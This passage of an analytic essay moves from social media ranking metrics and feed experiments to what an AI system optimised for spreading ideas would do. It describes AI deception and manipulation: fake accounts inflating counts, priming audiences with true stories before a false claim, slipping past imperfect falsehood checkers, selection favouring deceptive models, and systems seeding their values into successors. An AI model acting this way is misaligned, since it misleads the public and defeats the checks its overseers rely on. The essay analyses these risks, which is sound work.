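Viewing time covers the most people, since everyone who scrolls past a post spends some time viewing it. A May 2026 version of X's algorithm code predicts it twice, once as a yes-or-no event and once as a duration, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. In October 2026, Elon Musk, who owns X, announced new models to predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read it to the end. This would help the platform find long explanations that few people like. But a heated argument can also hold attention, and reading time does not measure accuracy or quality, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out.

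Engagement metrics cover retention the least. A platform can record what someone did within seconds of seeing a post, but it can't observe what they remember a month later unless they write about it. Bookmarks are the closest measure of retention in the table, and by Mick's reading, X gives them no weight.

None of these metrics measures whether anyone came to hold the idea. A woman might read about a trick for remembering names, use it for the rest of her life and teach it to her colleagues, while the platform records only ten seconds of viewing time. Someone else might like, comment on and repost a joke, then forget it by evening. The platform would count the second person as far more engaged, although only the first became a lasting host.

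### When engagement and spread disagree

Two invented posts show how rankings by engagement and by spread can differ. One is a poll about pineapple on pizza, and 8% of viewers like it while 0.5% reshare it. The other is a safety notice about a faulty car seat for children, and 3% of viewers like it while 2% reshare it. Each reshare reaches 150 new people.

Poll: 0.005 × 150 = 0.75 new viewings per viewing

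Notice: 0.02 × 150 = 3 new viewings per viewing

The poll therefore dies out. If 1,000 people see each item at the start, the poll collects about 4,000 viewings in all, while the notice reaches 40,000 after three rounds of sharing and is still growing. The poll ranks above the notice on likes per viewing, even though the notice spreads further.

Comparing total likes gives a different result. By then the notice has about 1,200 likes, while the poll will never have more than about 320, because far more people have seen the notice. A large total may reflect a wide audience, a strong reaction from each viewer, or both. Dividing total likes by viewings separates the effect of audience size from the strength of the reaction.

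The weights in a ranking formula determine whether the poll or the notice ranks higher. With X's August weights for likes and reposts, the poll scores 0.045 and the notice 0.035. The notice would rank first if the repost weight were above about 1.7. If everyone who shares the posts copied the link instead of reposting, X's weight of 20 for copying a link would give the notice 0.415 and the poll 0.14. X's formula therefore partly ranks posts by spread, though Antipov's list gives no reason for the high weight. It may simply compensate for how rarely people copy links, as the weight for reports does for how rarely people report posts.

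The calculation so far assumes that posts spread only through reshares, but an algorithmic feed also shows them to strangers. Suppose the platform gives a post ten extra viewings for every like. Each viewing of the poll then leads to 0.8 new viewings through the ranking and 0.75 through reshares. The total of 1.55 is above one, so its audience keeps growing. In Heylighen's terms, the platform has raised T, the number of potential new hosts the post reaches. This lets a post spread even if people enjoy it but rarely pass it on, which a chain letter could not do.

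Some posts spread because people dislike them. Suppose a man posts that the city should ban dogs, and 200 dog owners quote his post with angry comments, each to 150 people. The post gains 200 copies and 30,000 views, but if all the viewers like dogs, it gains no adopters. The belief that somebody wants to ban dogs does gain adopters, but that is a different meme. X's formula would count the angry quotes in the post's favour.

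A low ratio of likes to reposts is some evidence that people are sharing a post to condemn it, since people seldom like what they condemn. Mick found a rule in X's code that would cut the scores of posts from strangers by 70% if they had more than seven reposts per 100 likes. X had switched the rule off, and he says the company calls what the rule detects "negativity". The rule would probably penalise the message about dogs, but it would also penalise the notice about the car seat, which has 67 reposts per 100 likes. It would not penalise the poll, which has about six. People also repost warnings without liking them, so reaction counts don't show whether people are sharing a post as a warning or to denounce it.

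### Goodhart's law

A platform that ranks by engagement uses it as a proxy, a measurable quantity that it optimises in place of its actual goal. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. This is known as Goodhart's law, and is now usually taken to mean that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

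Replies are a simple example. Suppose a platform carries 900 calm posts, which draw ten interested replies each, and 100 provocative posts, which draw 30 angry replies each. Three-quarters of all replies express interest, so a reply is reasonable evidence that someone valued a post. The platform then starts ranking posts by replies. Authors notice that provocative posts reach more people, and soon half of the 1,000 posts are provocative. The platform's metric rises by two-thirds, from 12,000 replies to 20,000, but the number of interested replies falls from 9,000 to 5,000.

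The proxy in the example failed because authors responded to the ranking, which they could do without cheating. A proxy can also fail when authors don't respond to it. The posts with the highest scores can be unrepresentative even when higher-scoring posts are better on average, as with the most appealing claims in the earlier example about truth.

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour posts that led to conversations between people, and said he expected users to spend less time on the site as a result. Internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 show that the company gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. Staff later warned that the change rewarded outrage. One European political party had told the company that the new ranking had led it to increase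 its share of negative posts from about half to 80%. Facebook was using comments as a proxy for meaningful conversation, and parties found that attacks produced comments more reliably.

X has tried to stop authors from exploiting its ranking formula. According to Mick, it labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, such as "like if you agree". X says that predicted replies to a labelled post do not count towards its rank, but Mick could not confirm that this step was active. Such rules remove one way of raising the score, but authors can look for others.

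### Whether engagement tracks what people value

Platforms have a reasonable case for using engagement. People's behaviour reveals something about their preferences, and may be a more accurate guide than surveys, in which people may overstate their interest in subjects such as foreign news and poetry. Behavioural data is also plentiful, whereas few users answer questions about individual posts. X's formula weights dislikes heavily, so a post that annoys many people can rank below one that few people react to. Users also seem to return more often when engagement determines what they see. In the field experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), 82% of those who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

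But people can spend time on something without being glad of it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered study, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that put the newest posts first. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose. This weakens the platforms' case for ranking political posts by engagement, but it is little evidence about other subjects, such as recipes or football.

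*Value misalignment of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, examined which reactions distort the feed's ranking. In September and October 2024, 715 American users filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition and care for others, and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. A language model identified the values each post expressed. According to Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan con los* (2026), users' values had a rank correlation of 0.302 with those in posts from accounts they followed, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 perfect opposition. Their correlation with the values the algorithm amplified was −0.150. Both correlations are weak, but the second is negative, even though the algorithm is supposed to find what people care about.

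Users mainly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, and mainly replied to posts that contradicted them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises the study as showing that people engage more with content they disagree with, but this is true only of replies, which made up 6.8% of interactions. Replies were influential because they were weighted heavily: Infobae reports that X's documentation gave a reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. At that weight, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the total if all other interactions had been likes. In the August 2026 code, a reply has ten times the weight of a like, which would reduce that share to about 42%.

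The same study therefore partly supports the platforms, since the most common reactions did reflect what users valued. A formula that relied on likes and reposts might have done much better than one that gave replies such a high weight. X seems to have reached a similar conclusion. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) quotes the company's former head of product as saying that angry replies had boosted ragebait and that X changed its reply predictor for this reason.

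The study was observational, as Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X* notes, so it does not establish that replies caused the mismatch. Epstein says that the effect was particularly clear among Democrats, who replied more often to posts that clashed with their values, but he does not know why. Another possible explanation is that the algorithm favoured conservative posts for everyone. It mostly amplified posts about tradition, public order and conformity to rules, which conservatives tend to value more. In that case, Democrats would have seen more posts they disagreed with even if they had never replied to any. Testing whether replies were the cause would require changing their weight for a random group of users and leaving everything else alone.

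### What changing a feed does to opinions

Most platform studies record what people see or do. A few also ask what they think afterwards, which comes closer to measuring adoption. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For ten days, they moved these posts up in the feeds of some of their 1,256 participants and down in the feeds of others. This changed how participants felt about the other party, and seeing more of these posts immediately made them sadder and angrier.

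Gauthier and colleagues instead compared X's whole algorithmic feed with a chronological one. They paid American users to stay on one of the two, chosen at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, the default.

Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 41% of those who switched held an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty, hostility towards the other party and life satisfaction did not change detectably.

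Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political opinions. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election had found the same, although people on the chronological feed saw quite different political posts and used the platforms less. Many readers took that as evidence that feeds don't affect politics, but Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's effects may persist after it is switched off. People on the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative accounts, and those who later left the feed kept following them, so they could keep seeing similar posts.

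The comparison has some weaknesses. Only about 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed, and they had chosen to leave the default, so they may respond differently from other users. The algorithm has changed a lot since 2023. The experiment also tested the feed as a whole, so it can't show whether the conservative shift came from ranking by engagement or from another part of the system.

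The null result on hostility is compatible with the findings of Piccardi and colleagues. An algorithmic feed changes many things, some of which may offset others, whereas their experiment changed only one kind of post and could vary it more strongly. Together, the experiments suggest that what a feed displays can affect people's opinions and feelings, but that engagement is a poor guide to the size of the effect. For example, the Facebook and Instagram study found that use dropped without any detectable change in attitudes.

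### Other things to rank by

A platform could ask people what they want to see and rank posts by their answers. Milli and colleagues examined what this would do to Twitter's feed and found that it would show fewer angry, partisan and hostile posts. It might also show people more posts that agree with their existing views, because a reader may dislike a good argument against her own party and say so.

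Asking users about every post is also impractical. Few would answer, so the platform would have to train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and those predictions would be another proxy. Authors would learn which posts people approve of in surveys, just as they learned which ones get replies. The incentive might be healthier, but Goodhart's law would still apply.

An easier approach is to ask people once about their values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users give more or less weight to values such as tradition or tolerance. A program then uses these weights to rank posts by how strongly they express each value. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people could use the controls to produce feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. The results show that the controls work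 as intended, but not that people are better informed or happier with them after a year. Stanford HAI reports Epstein's own worry that such feeds could do little more than echo their users' tastes.

Bridging avoids this problem by rewarding posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of. X already uses a version of it in Community Notes, which lets users write corrections to posts and rate one another's corrections. In outline, the program places each rater at a viewpoint v, which it infers from their past ratings, and fits a line to the ratings of each note:

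rating = b + s × v

The slope s measures how much approval depends on the rater's side, and b is the expected rating from someone in the middle. The program selects notes with a high b. Suppose the two sides are at v = 1 and v = −1. A partisan note has 90 raters on the first side, 90% of whom find it helpful, and 10 on the second, 10% of whom do. Its overall approval is 82% only because the first side has more raters, and its b is 0.5. A note that 60% of each side finds helpful has a b of 0.6, so it ranks higher.

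Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) tested this method on Twitter in *Birdwatch*, named after the program now called Community Notes. People who saw notes the program had selected were less likely to reshare the posts those notes addressed. This is evidence that bridging can choose useful corrections, but ranking a whole feed is a different task. A feed ranked only by approval from both sides might contain little except uncontroversial posts, such as photographs of puppies.

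Bridging also works against true claims that one side refuses to accept. If 80% of one group and 5% of the other approve of an accurate report about a scandal, the report will rank below almost any harmless remark. The results also depend on which divide between users the program finds. A ranking that bridges political parties may still favour claims about a small religious minority that most members of both parties believe, and the minority has too few members to affect the score.

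## What an AI system that optimised for spread would do

Ranking programs on social platforms choose among posts that people have written. A language model can also write the posts, and a model with access to accounts can publish them, record how people react and try something else. The phrase "optimises for spread" covers at least four cases, and such a system would behave differently in each.

In the simplest case, a process outside the system filters its outputs. An advertising firm asks a model for 200 slogans, publishes them all and keeps the five that people reshare most. Selection acts on the slogans, as it did on chain letters, but doesn't change the model, which would write much the same slogans tomorrow.

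The firm could instead train the model, using reshares as the reward. Training would change the model's parameters so that it writes more slogans like the successful ones. The reward measures spread, but the model may learn only a style.

A spread-seeking system predicts how each action will affect the number of people who hold an idea, and chooses an action based on that prediction. A developer could create one by telling a capable model to make a slogan spread as widely as possible. Training on reshares might also produce one by accident.

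In the last case, the system itself spreads, or a persona does. A persona is a character that a language model presents in conversation. A user might grow fond of one and post the instructions that produce it, and other people might paste them into their own chats. The persona would then spread even though nobody trained a model to spread anything.

All four could produce the same slogans, so the slogans alone don't show which case applies. The differences appear when circumstances change. Suppose slogans phrased as questions get the most reshares in spring, but the public is tired of them by summer. The filter will start to keep other slogans, provided the model still writes some. A model that the firm trained in spring will keep writing questions until someone retrains it. A spread-seeking system will drop the questions as soon as it learns of the change, because they were only a means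 of spreading. A persona that won its users by asking questions will probably lose them to other personas.

### Why a reward for spread need not produce the goal of spread

Training by reward makes a model more likely to repeat what earned reward. A model that writes headlines might earn many reshares because it has learned to put a number in every headline, because it tries to make readers angry, or because it tries to make headlines spread. If all three would have earned the same reward in training, the reward gives no reason to expect one over another. Putting a number in every headline may well be the easiest to learn, since it requires no predictions about readers.

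In a 2022 essay on memetics and AI, Farlow, Rush and Ceruti give a common example from evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, but people want sex, and contraception lets them have it without reproducing. In AI research, the base objective is the quantity that training optimises, and a mesa-objective is a goal that the trained system itself pursues. An agent trained to find the way out of mazes might instead learn to go to the exit sign, and would do so even when the exit is somewhere else.

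Farlow and her co-authors, who say they are not experts in AI safety, suggest that AI systems could also have a third, "memetic" objective. They draw on the example of religion, which may spread at the expense of both reproduction and what people want. Their suggestion is speculative, and "objective" may be the wrong word, because a doctrine can gain followers when its features get it repeated, even if nobody has its spread as a goal. Similarly, an AI system's outputs could be filtered by how well they spread without the system seeking to spread them.

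*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) offers more precise terms. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. Suppose a model's reward is the number of reshares a headline gets in its first hour. If making readers more suspicious of officials would increase the reshares of next year's headlines, an incentive to do so is present. But it may stay hidden, because training never credits this year's headline with next year's reshares.

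Krueger and colleagues tested whether such incentives stay hidden. In one test, a simple learner chose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point in that round but raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers trained the learner only on the current round's reward, so it should have learned to defect, and learners trained alone almost always did. The researchers then trained several learners side by side, while a program periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the learners often cooperated, because those that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the program compared them, so it copied them.

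The researchers had not changed the reward, but adding a round of selection was enough to favour a long-term strategy in learners they had trained to consider only the present. One type of learner cooperated in three of five runs even without the extra selection. It tended to repeat its previous move, so when it cooperated it was usually also receiving the benefit of having cooperated before, which made cooperation look better than it was.

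A company could unintentionally add a similar round of selection. It might train headline-writing models on first-hour reshares, then every few months keep whichever model had built the largest audience. This could favour models whose headlines change readers over months, even though each reward covers only the first hour. The learners in these tests were extremely simple, so the results don't show how often this would happen with a language model.

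### Selection without a goal

Two models from April 2026 describe what selection could do to populations of AI systems that have no goal of spreading. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) imagines programs that design their own successors. Each program proposes possible successors with certain probabilities, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people give its descendants. A successor may have almost nothing in common with its parent, so Harris replaces the small random mutations of biology with an endlessly branching tree of designs. He treats the proposals as a mechanical result of each program's code and doesn't find it helpful to describe them in terms of intentions.

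Fitness need not rise in this model. If every program designs a worse successor, there are no fitter programs for selection to favour. A program's own fitness can also be a poor guide to the success of its line. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If both start with one unit of population, A's line has three units after one generation and stays there. B's line has one unit after the first generation, two after the second and four after the third, when it overtakes A's. Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor per generation its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

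Harris then adds a condition called η-locking, under which every program has at least a fixed probability, η, of proposing a locked copy of itself that can only reproduce unchanged. He proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value the lines can reach, because locked copies preserve each success and the fittest of them eventually outgrow everything else.

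If people award computing power partly because a program has deceived them, deception evolves to its limit in this model, even when capability adds much more to fitness. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 3. A program reaches the highest total, 13, only with the maximum of both. The proof assumes that the two contributions add up and evolve independently, so that a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to have capable successors. If deception used up memory that capability needed, the fittest program might be less deceptive. The model also leaves out communication between programs and any reaction to what people do.

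Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still find ways to cheat on the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators. This remedy is hardly available when fitness depends on spread, because people's judgement determines whether they adopt an idea. If people gave more computing power to programs that won more adopters, selection would favour whatever persuades people, including deception wherever it worked.

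Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, looks at populations in which test scores decide which models have descendants. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, one for how well it does on the test and one for its true value to the world. A belief counts as deceptive if it does well on the test but has negative value. When the two numbers have a correlation of ρ, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

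1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This is 25% if the test is unrelated to value, and still about 10% at a correlation of 0.8.

In the simplest version, selection using a test unrelated to true value left about 35% of beliefs deceptive. As the correlation between test score and true value rose from zero to one, the final population's average true value rose from −0.03 to 0.40, while its average test score stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43. Someone who saw only the scores could not have distinguished a good population from a worthless one. The same could happen if developers kept whichever models won the most adopters.

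Another version draws beliefs from three clusters: beneficial, roughly neutral and deceptive. When 10% of the beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 31.8% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive. The real increase is probably smaller, because the two percentages use different definitions. The 10% includes only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 31.8% includes every belief with a good score and a negative value. The neutral cluster lies close to zero on both scales, so many of its beliefs would have met the second definition from the start.

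Eicher also tried several remedies. On its own, changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the population's true value. Making evaluators gradually better at recognising value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but models also did worse on the test. Only combining both remedies with random changes in the models' beliefs reduced deception, by 8.7 points, without a detectable loss in test scores. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

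Eicher describes the simulations as models of memetic evolution, in which companies copy data and designs from successful AI models. The simulations treat beliefs as separate units with mostly fixed values, which is a considerable simplification. Neither Harris nor Eicher measured a real population of AI systems, so their results are about what selection can do under stated conditions.

### The objective and the ways to raise it

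A spread-seeking system needs a definition of what it is trying to increase. The natural candidate is the expected number of adopters at a chosen time T. If the system takes action a, this is

J(a) = P₁(a) + P₂(a) + … + Pₙ(a)

where Pᵢ(a) is the probability that person i holds the meme at time T, given that action. Suppose a campaign gives each of 1,000 people a 20% chance of holding an idea at the end of the month, and each of 9,000 others a 1% chance. Its J is 200 + 90, or 290. The system compares such figures for the actions available to it and takes the one with the highest.

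Whoever writes the objective has to choose the population, the time and whether the meme is fixed. If the system has to spread the fact that a certain car seat is faulty, it can change only how it presents that fact. If the objective counts adopters of anything the system posts, the system can start a rumour about an actor instead.

The system could raise J, or the number that stands for it, in several ways.

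| What the system changes | Main effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The message | More people accept or remember it | Trying 1,000 wordings on small groups and publishing the best |
| The audience's preferences | Later messages meet less resistance | Showing months of crime stories before claiming that crime is out of control |
| Hosts' urge to repeat it | Each host expresses it more often | Telling readers that good parents would warn others |
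| The channels | Each expression reaches more people | Opening accounts, translating the message, paying popular users |
| Rival ideas | Fewer people reject or drop it | Telling readers that anyone who disputes it is corrupt |
| The counter | The recorded number rises without new adopters | Having fake accounts post the message to one another |

Small changes have a large combined effect because the factors in Heylighen's formula multiply. A meme with a fitness of 0.8 is dying out. If a system raised assimilation, expression and transmission by 20% each, fitness would rise to 0.8 × 1.2³, or about 1.4, and the meme would spread. None of those changes has to be objectionable. A public health agency also tests its leaflets, translates them and asks readers to tell their neighbours.

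The system can't observe who holds an idea, so its reward has to come from a measurement, which it may be able to manipulate. Suppose $1,000 would pay for either a campaign that wins 500 adopters or 20,000 automated posts that nobody reads. If the measurement is the number of posts, the system would earn much more reward from the automated posts. This is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, because the proxy can rise without anyone changing their mind. Surveys are harder to fake, but a system could still encourage people to say they believe something they don't. If AI systems also count as hosts, the system could start more copies of a model that repeats the idea.

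What a system does also depends on its permissions. A program that suggests wordings to an editor can affect the message but can't open accounts. A system that runs a whole campaign, with a budget and access to the audience data, could use every method in the table.

### Changing what the audience wants

Researchers have studied the second method in the table the most, mainly in programs that recommend articles or videos. Krueger and colleagues note that a recommender tasked with predicting clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. For example, it might strengthen each user's existing interests or drive away people with unusual tastes. The researchers call such a change "auto-induced distributional shift", because the program alters the population whose clicks it has to predict.

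In a simulated news site, showing an article to a user increased that type of user's interest in the topic. Users came back more often if they liked the top article and less often if they didn't. After a few hundred steps, the site usually had only one type of user left. Adding the same kind of selection among learners as in the game made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of users faster and shifted users' interests further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit their influence on users.

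Recommendations change users in this environment because the researchers built it that way, so it can't show whether real news sites change theirs. It does show that a stronger optimiser can change users more even when its task stays the same. The researchers also tried moving each learner between separate copies of the environment, so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

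How far ahead a system plans can change which posts it shows, as an invented example illustrates. A man clicks on 30% of the gardening posts he sees. He starts out clicking on only 10% of political posts, but each one he sees raises his chance of clicking on the next by two percentage points, up to a limit of 60%. Over ten posts, a gardening feed gets three clicks on average and a politics feed gets 1.9. Over 100 posts, gardening gets 30 and politics gets 53.5. Politics becomes the better choice once the system plans more than 21 posts ahead, because the clicks it gains by changing the man's tastes then outnumber the clicks it loses early on.

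*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that systems rewarded for long-term engagement have this kind of incentive. Some preferences are easier to satisfy, because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. Ordinary engagement metrics give no weight to a user's original preferences, so a system could replace all of them without lowering its score, as long as the user stayed engaged.

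The researchers propose estimating how a new recommender would change people's preferences before releasing it. They train a model on records of past users to predict the change, then compare it with "safe" shifts, such as how the same people's preferences would have developed if the recommendations were random. A recommender gets a bad rating if people like what it shows them much more than they would have without its influence. In the gardening example, the political feed gets 53.5 clicks from the man it has changed. If his tastes would otherwise have stayed the same, he would have clicked on only ten of those posts, a gap of 43.5 clicks. The gap for the gardening feed is zero.

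In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender rewarded for long-term engagement pushed simulated users' preferences towards a single point. A recommender that considered only the next choice had a weaker version of the same effect. By the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-term one, which did 40% worse than a recommender penalised for unsafe preference shifts. The penalised recommender still generated engagement. The researchers wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

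Their measure may also penalise changes that people would welcome. A woman who discovers a love of opera through a recommender has moved away from what random recommendations would have given her. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. Removing the incentive is often better, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments.

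An AI system optimised to maximise next year's number of believers in a government cover-up might spend this year posting true stories about official incompetence. None of the stories would mention the cover-up, and someone checking each post for accuracy would find no errors. But the stories would make the audience more willing to believe the cover-up claim when the system later posted it.

### An argument for harm

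One can put the case for expecting harm from a spread-seeking system as follows:

1. The system takes whichever action it predicts will win the most adopters.
2. In some situations, falsehood or manipulation would win more adopters than any honest action.
3. The system can recognise such situations and act on them.
4. Nothing in its objective counts against falsehood or manipulation.

If all four premises are true of the same system, it will sometimes deceive or manipulate people. Manipulation here means influencing people by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement rather than by giving them reasons. This leaves the question of how many systems fit all four premises.

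The first premise is true by definition of a spread-seeking system, but not of a model that has only learned a catchy style. Such a model may still produce falsehoods if they earned reward in training, but that is a different argument and predicts different behaviour. A model with a habit of exaggerating will exaggerate even where plain facts would spread better, whereas a spread-seeking system would use the plain facts.

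The evidence that a claim's truth can have almost no effect on how far it spreads supports the second premise, though that evidence mostly concerns reposts, not beliefs. But the premise requires only that falsehood work better in some situations, and it surely does, for instance when the subject is remote and the audience already half believes the claim. A falsehood can even help spread a true message. A system with the task of publicising the faulty car seat might invent a child's death to get more parents to pay attention.

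The third premise depends on capability, which experiments with language models have begun to measure. The experiment with parallel music charts suggests that no system could reliably predict which single item will become a hit. But a system that publishes thousands of messages doesn't need to, because it can find out which approaches do better on average. It also has to be able to act on what it finds, and many systems can't publish anything without a person's approval.

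Developers have the most control over the fourth premise. Krueger and colleagues observe that a performance metric specifies the ends a system should reach but not the means it may use. A developer can add a penalty for falsehood, but the penalty works only as well as the checker that detects falsehoods. Suppose the objective deducts 1,000 adopters for every falsehood caught, and the checker catches one in ten. The expected penalty for a lie is 100 adopters, so a lie that wins 500 still raises the system's score. If the checker caught nine in ten, the expected penalty would be 900 and the same lie would lower the score. Neither checker would flag the stories about official incompetence, because they are true.

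Readers and platforms may also punish deception. The system's objective doesn't need a separate penalty for this, because a ban or a loss of trust already reduces the number of adopters it can expect. This deters only lies that someone is likely to expose before time T. A system that also valued honesty for its own sake might refuse to lie even if nobody could find out, but it would then not be optimising for spread alone.

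The argument is therefore strong for a capable system that has wide permissions and aims only to increase the number of adopters, but much weaker for a model that writes catchy text under an editor's supervision. An honest system could also do harm, because true messages can be damaging. For example, it might spread a celebrity's home address if it found that people love to share it.

### How the time horizon changes the choice

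The choice of T can determine whether a false claim does better than a true one. Suppose one of each starts with 1,000 holders. The true claim's holders grow 1.1-fold each round. The false claim is more exciting, so its holders grow 1.5-fold each round for five rounds, then halve each round as people find out that it is false.

| Round | Holders of the true claim (thousands) | Holders of the false claim (thousands) |
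|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 17.4 | Almost none |

A system with T set at round 5 or 6 would choose the false claim, while one with T set at round 7 or later would choose the true claim, which has more holders from then on. The two systems could be equally capable and equally indifferent to truth, and differ only in the round at which their spread is measured.

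The result also depends on how the objective counts holders. If it adds up the holders from every round, as a platform might add up daily viewing time, the false claim stays ahead until round 13 because of its early success. If it counts adopters of any claim the system publishes, the system could release a new false claim every few rounds so that one is always near its peak.

A long horizon therefore helps the true claim only if people eventually discover that the false one is false and the system can't prevent this. It also gives the system more reason to interfere with that discovery. If the system could persuade holders of the false claim to ignore all corrections, so that their number stayed at 7,600 instead of halving, the false claim would lead until round 21.

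Lengthening the planning horizon also strengthens the incentive to change people. The system in the gardening example changed the man's tastes when it planned 100 posts ahead, but not when it planned ten ahead. A developer who extends the horizon to discourage short-lived falsehoods may therefore encourage slower manipulation.

### A fictional system that optimises for controversy

Honesty would not prevent every kind of harm, as Scott Alexander's 2018 science fiction short story *Sort by Controversial* illustrates. In it, a company trains a network on 1.7 billion comments from Reddit, a discussion site where users can sort posts by controversy. The network learns to predict controversy and then to generate statements that cause it. Its developers start with American politics and end up trying it on themselves.

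In a passage that Boing Boing reprints, the network produces a statement about how to design the company's software. The narrator thinks the design is obviously terrible, but Shiri, the programmer in charge of the network, thinks it is obviously right and more or less what they are already doing. They ask two senior colleagues, who split in the same way, and soon all four are fighting. Readers now call this kind of statement a "scissors statement". LessWrong's *scissors statements* defines it as a sentence chosen for its power to start bitter arguments, because readers feel strongly about it and take opposite sides.

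Everyone in the argument sincerely says what seems obvious to them, so a rule against falsehood would not have helped. This can also happen without the network having any goal. It predicts controversy, and people choose to use its predictions to generate statements.

Controversy reduces the share of readers who adopt a statement, but it can increase the total number of adopters because public argument brings the statement to more people. For example, a bland statement that reaches 1,000 people and is accepted by 80% of them gains 800 adopters. If argument carries a divisive statement to 10,000 people and 50% accept it, it gains 5,000. A system that optimised for spread could therefore choose to divide people even though division was never part of its objective.

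The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that statements this powerful exist. Its characters work together and could compare the two designs, but they keep fighting. In real disputes, people sometimes discover that they meant different things. Boing Boing reads the story as a metaphor for politics under engagement-driven media. A milder version of the story's mechanism is plausible, because some ranking formulas weight replies heavily.

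### Spread as a means to other goals

A system might try to spread an idea without caring about spread for its own sake. AI researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Farlow and colleagues list self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, improving technology and acquiring resources. Getting others to share the final goal is another useful intermediate goal for many large goals.

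People reason in this way about their own beliefs. Someone who wants to end meat-eating can achieve very little by changing only her own diet. If she persuades ten friends, they will eat less meat and may persuade others. A religion teaching that everyone needs saving gives its followers a similar reason to seek converts. It may then spread partly because followers deliberately try to spread it, and partly because selection favours doctrines that happen to encourage them to try.

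Suppose an AI system's goal is to have as many trees as possible, and its budget pays for planting 10,000 a year. If it spends a tenth of the budget on persuasion, it plants 1,000 fewer trees. If this persuades 50 people to plant 40 trees each, they add 2,000. The system therefore has a reason to spread its values, even though its goal is only about trees.

A system that optimised for planting trees would behave differently from one that optimised only for adopters. It would stop spending on persuasion once a dollar spent on planting produced more trees than a dollar spent on winning converts. It would have no use for fake accounts that post to one another, because they don't plant trees. It also couldn't replace its message with a catchier one about something else. But it would have the same reason to deceive people as a system that optimised for spread whenever a false belief about trees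 led them to plant more than a true one did.

Some goals give a system less reason to spread its values than others. A system that only has to book one flight has little to gain from converting anyone. A system whose goals people would oppose may do better to hide them, since every attempt at persuasion risks exposing them. Followers may also change the message as they pass it on, and end up wanting something the system doesn't. A system that could do everything it wanted without help would not need followers.

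Some of these drawbacks might not apply when the hosts are other AI systems. A system could write text that developers later use to train new models, or help design its own successors. If it did so in a way meant to give those models its own values, it would be spreading the values deliberately. In Harris's model, lines of similar programs can take over without any such intention, because locked copies of the fittest designs outgrow the rest. So if many systems held the same values, that would not show that any system had tried to spread them.

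## Experiments with language models trained to win an audience

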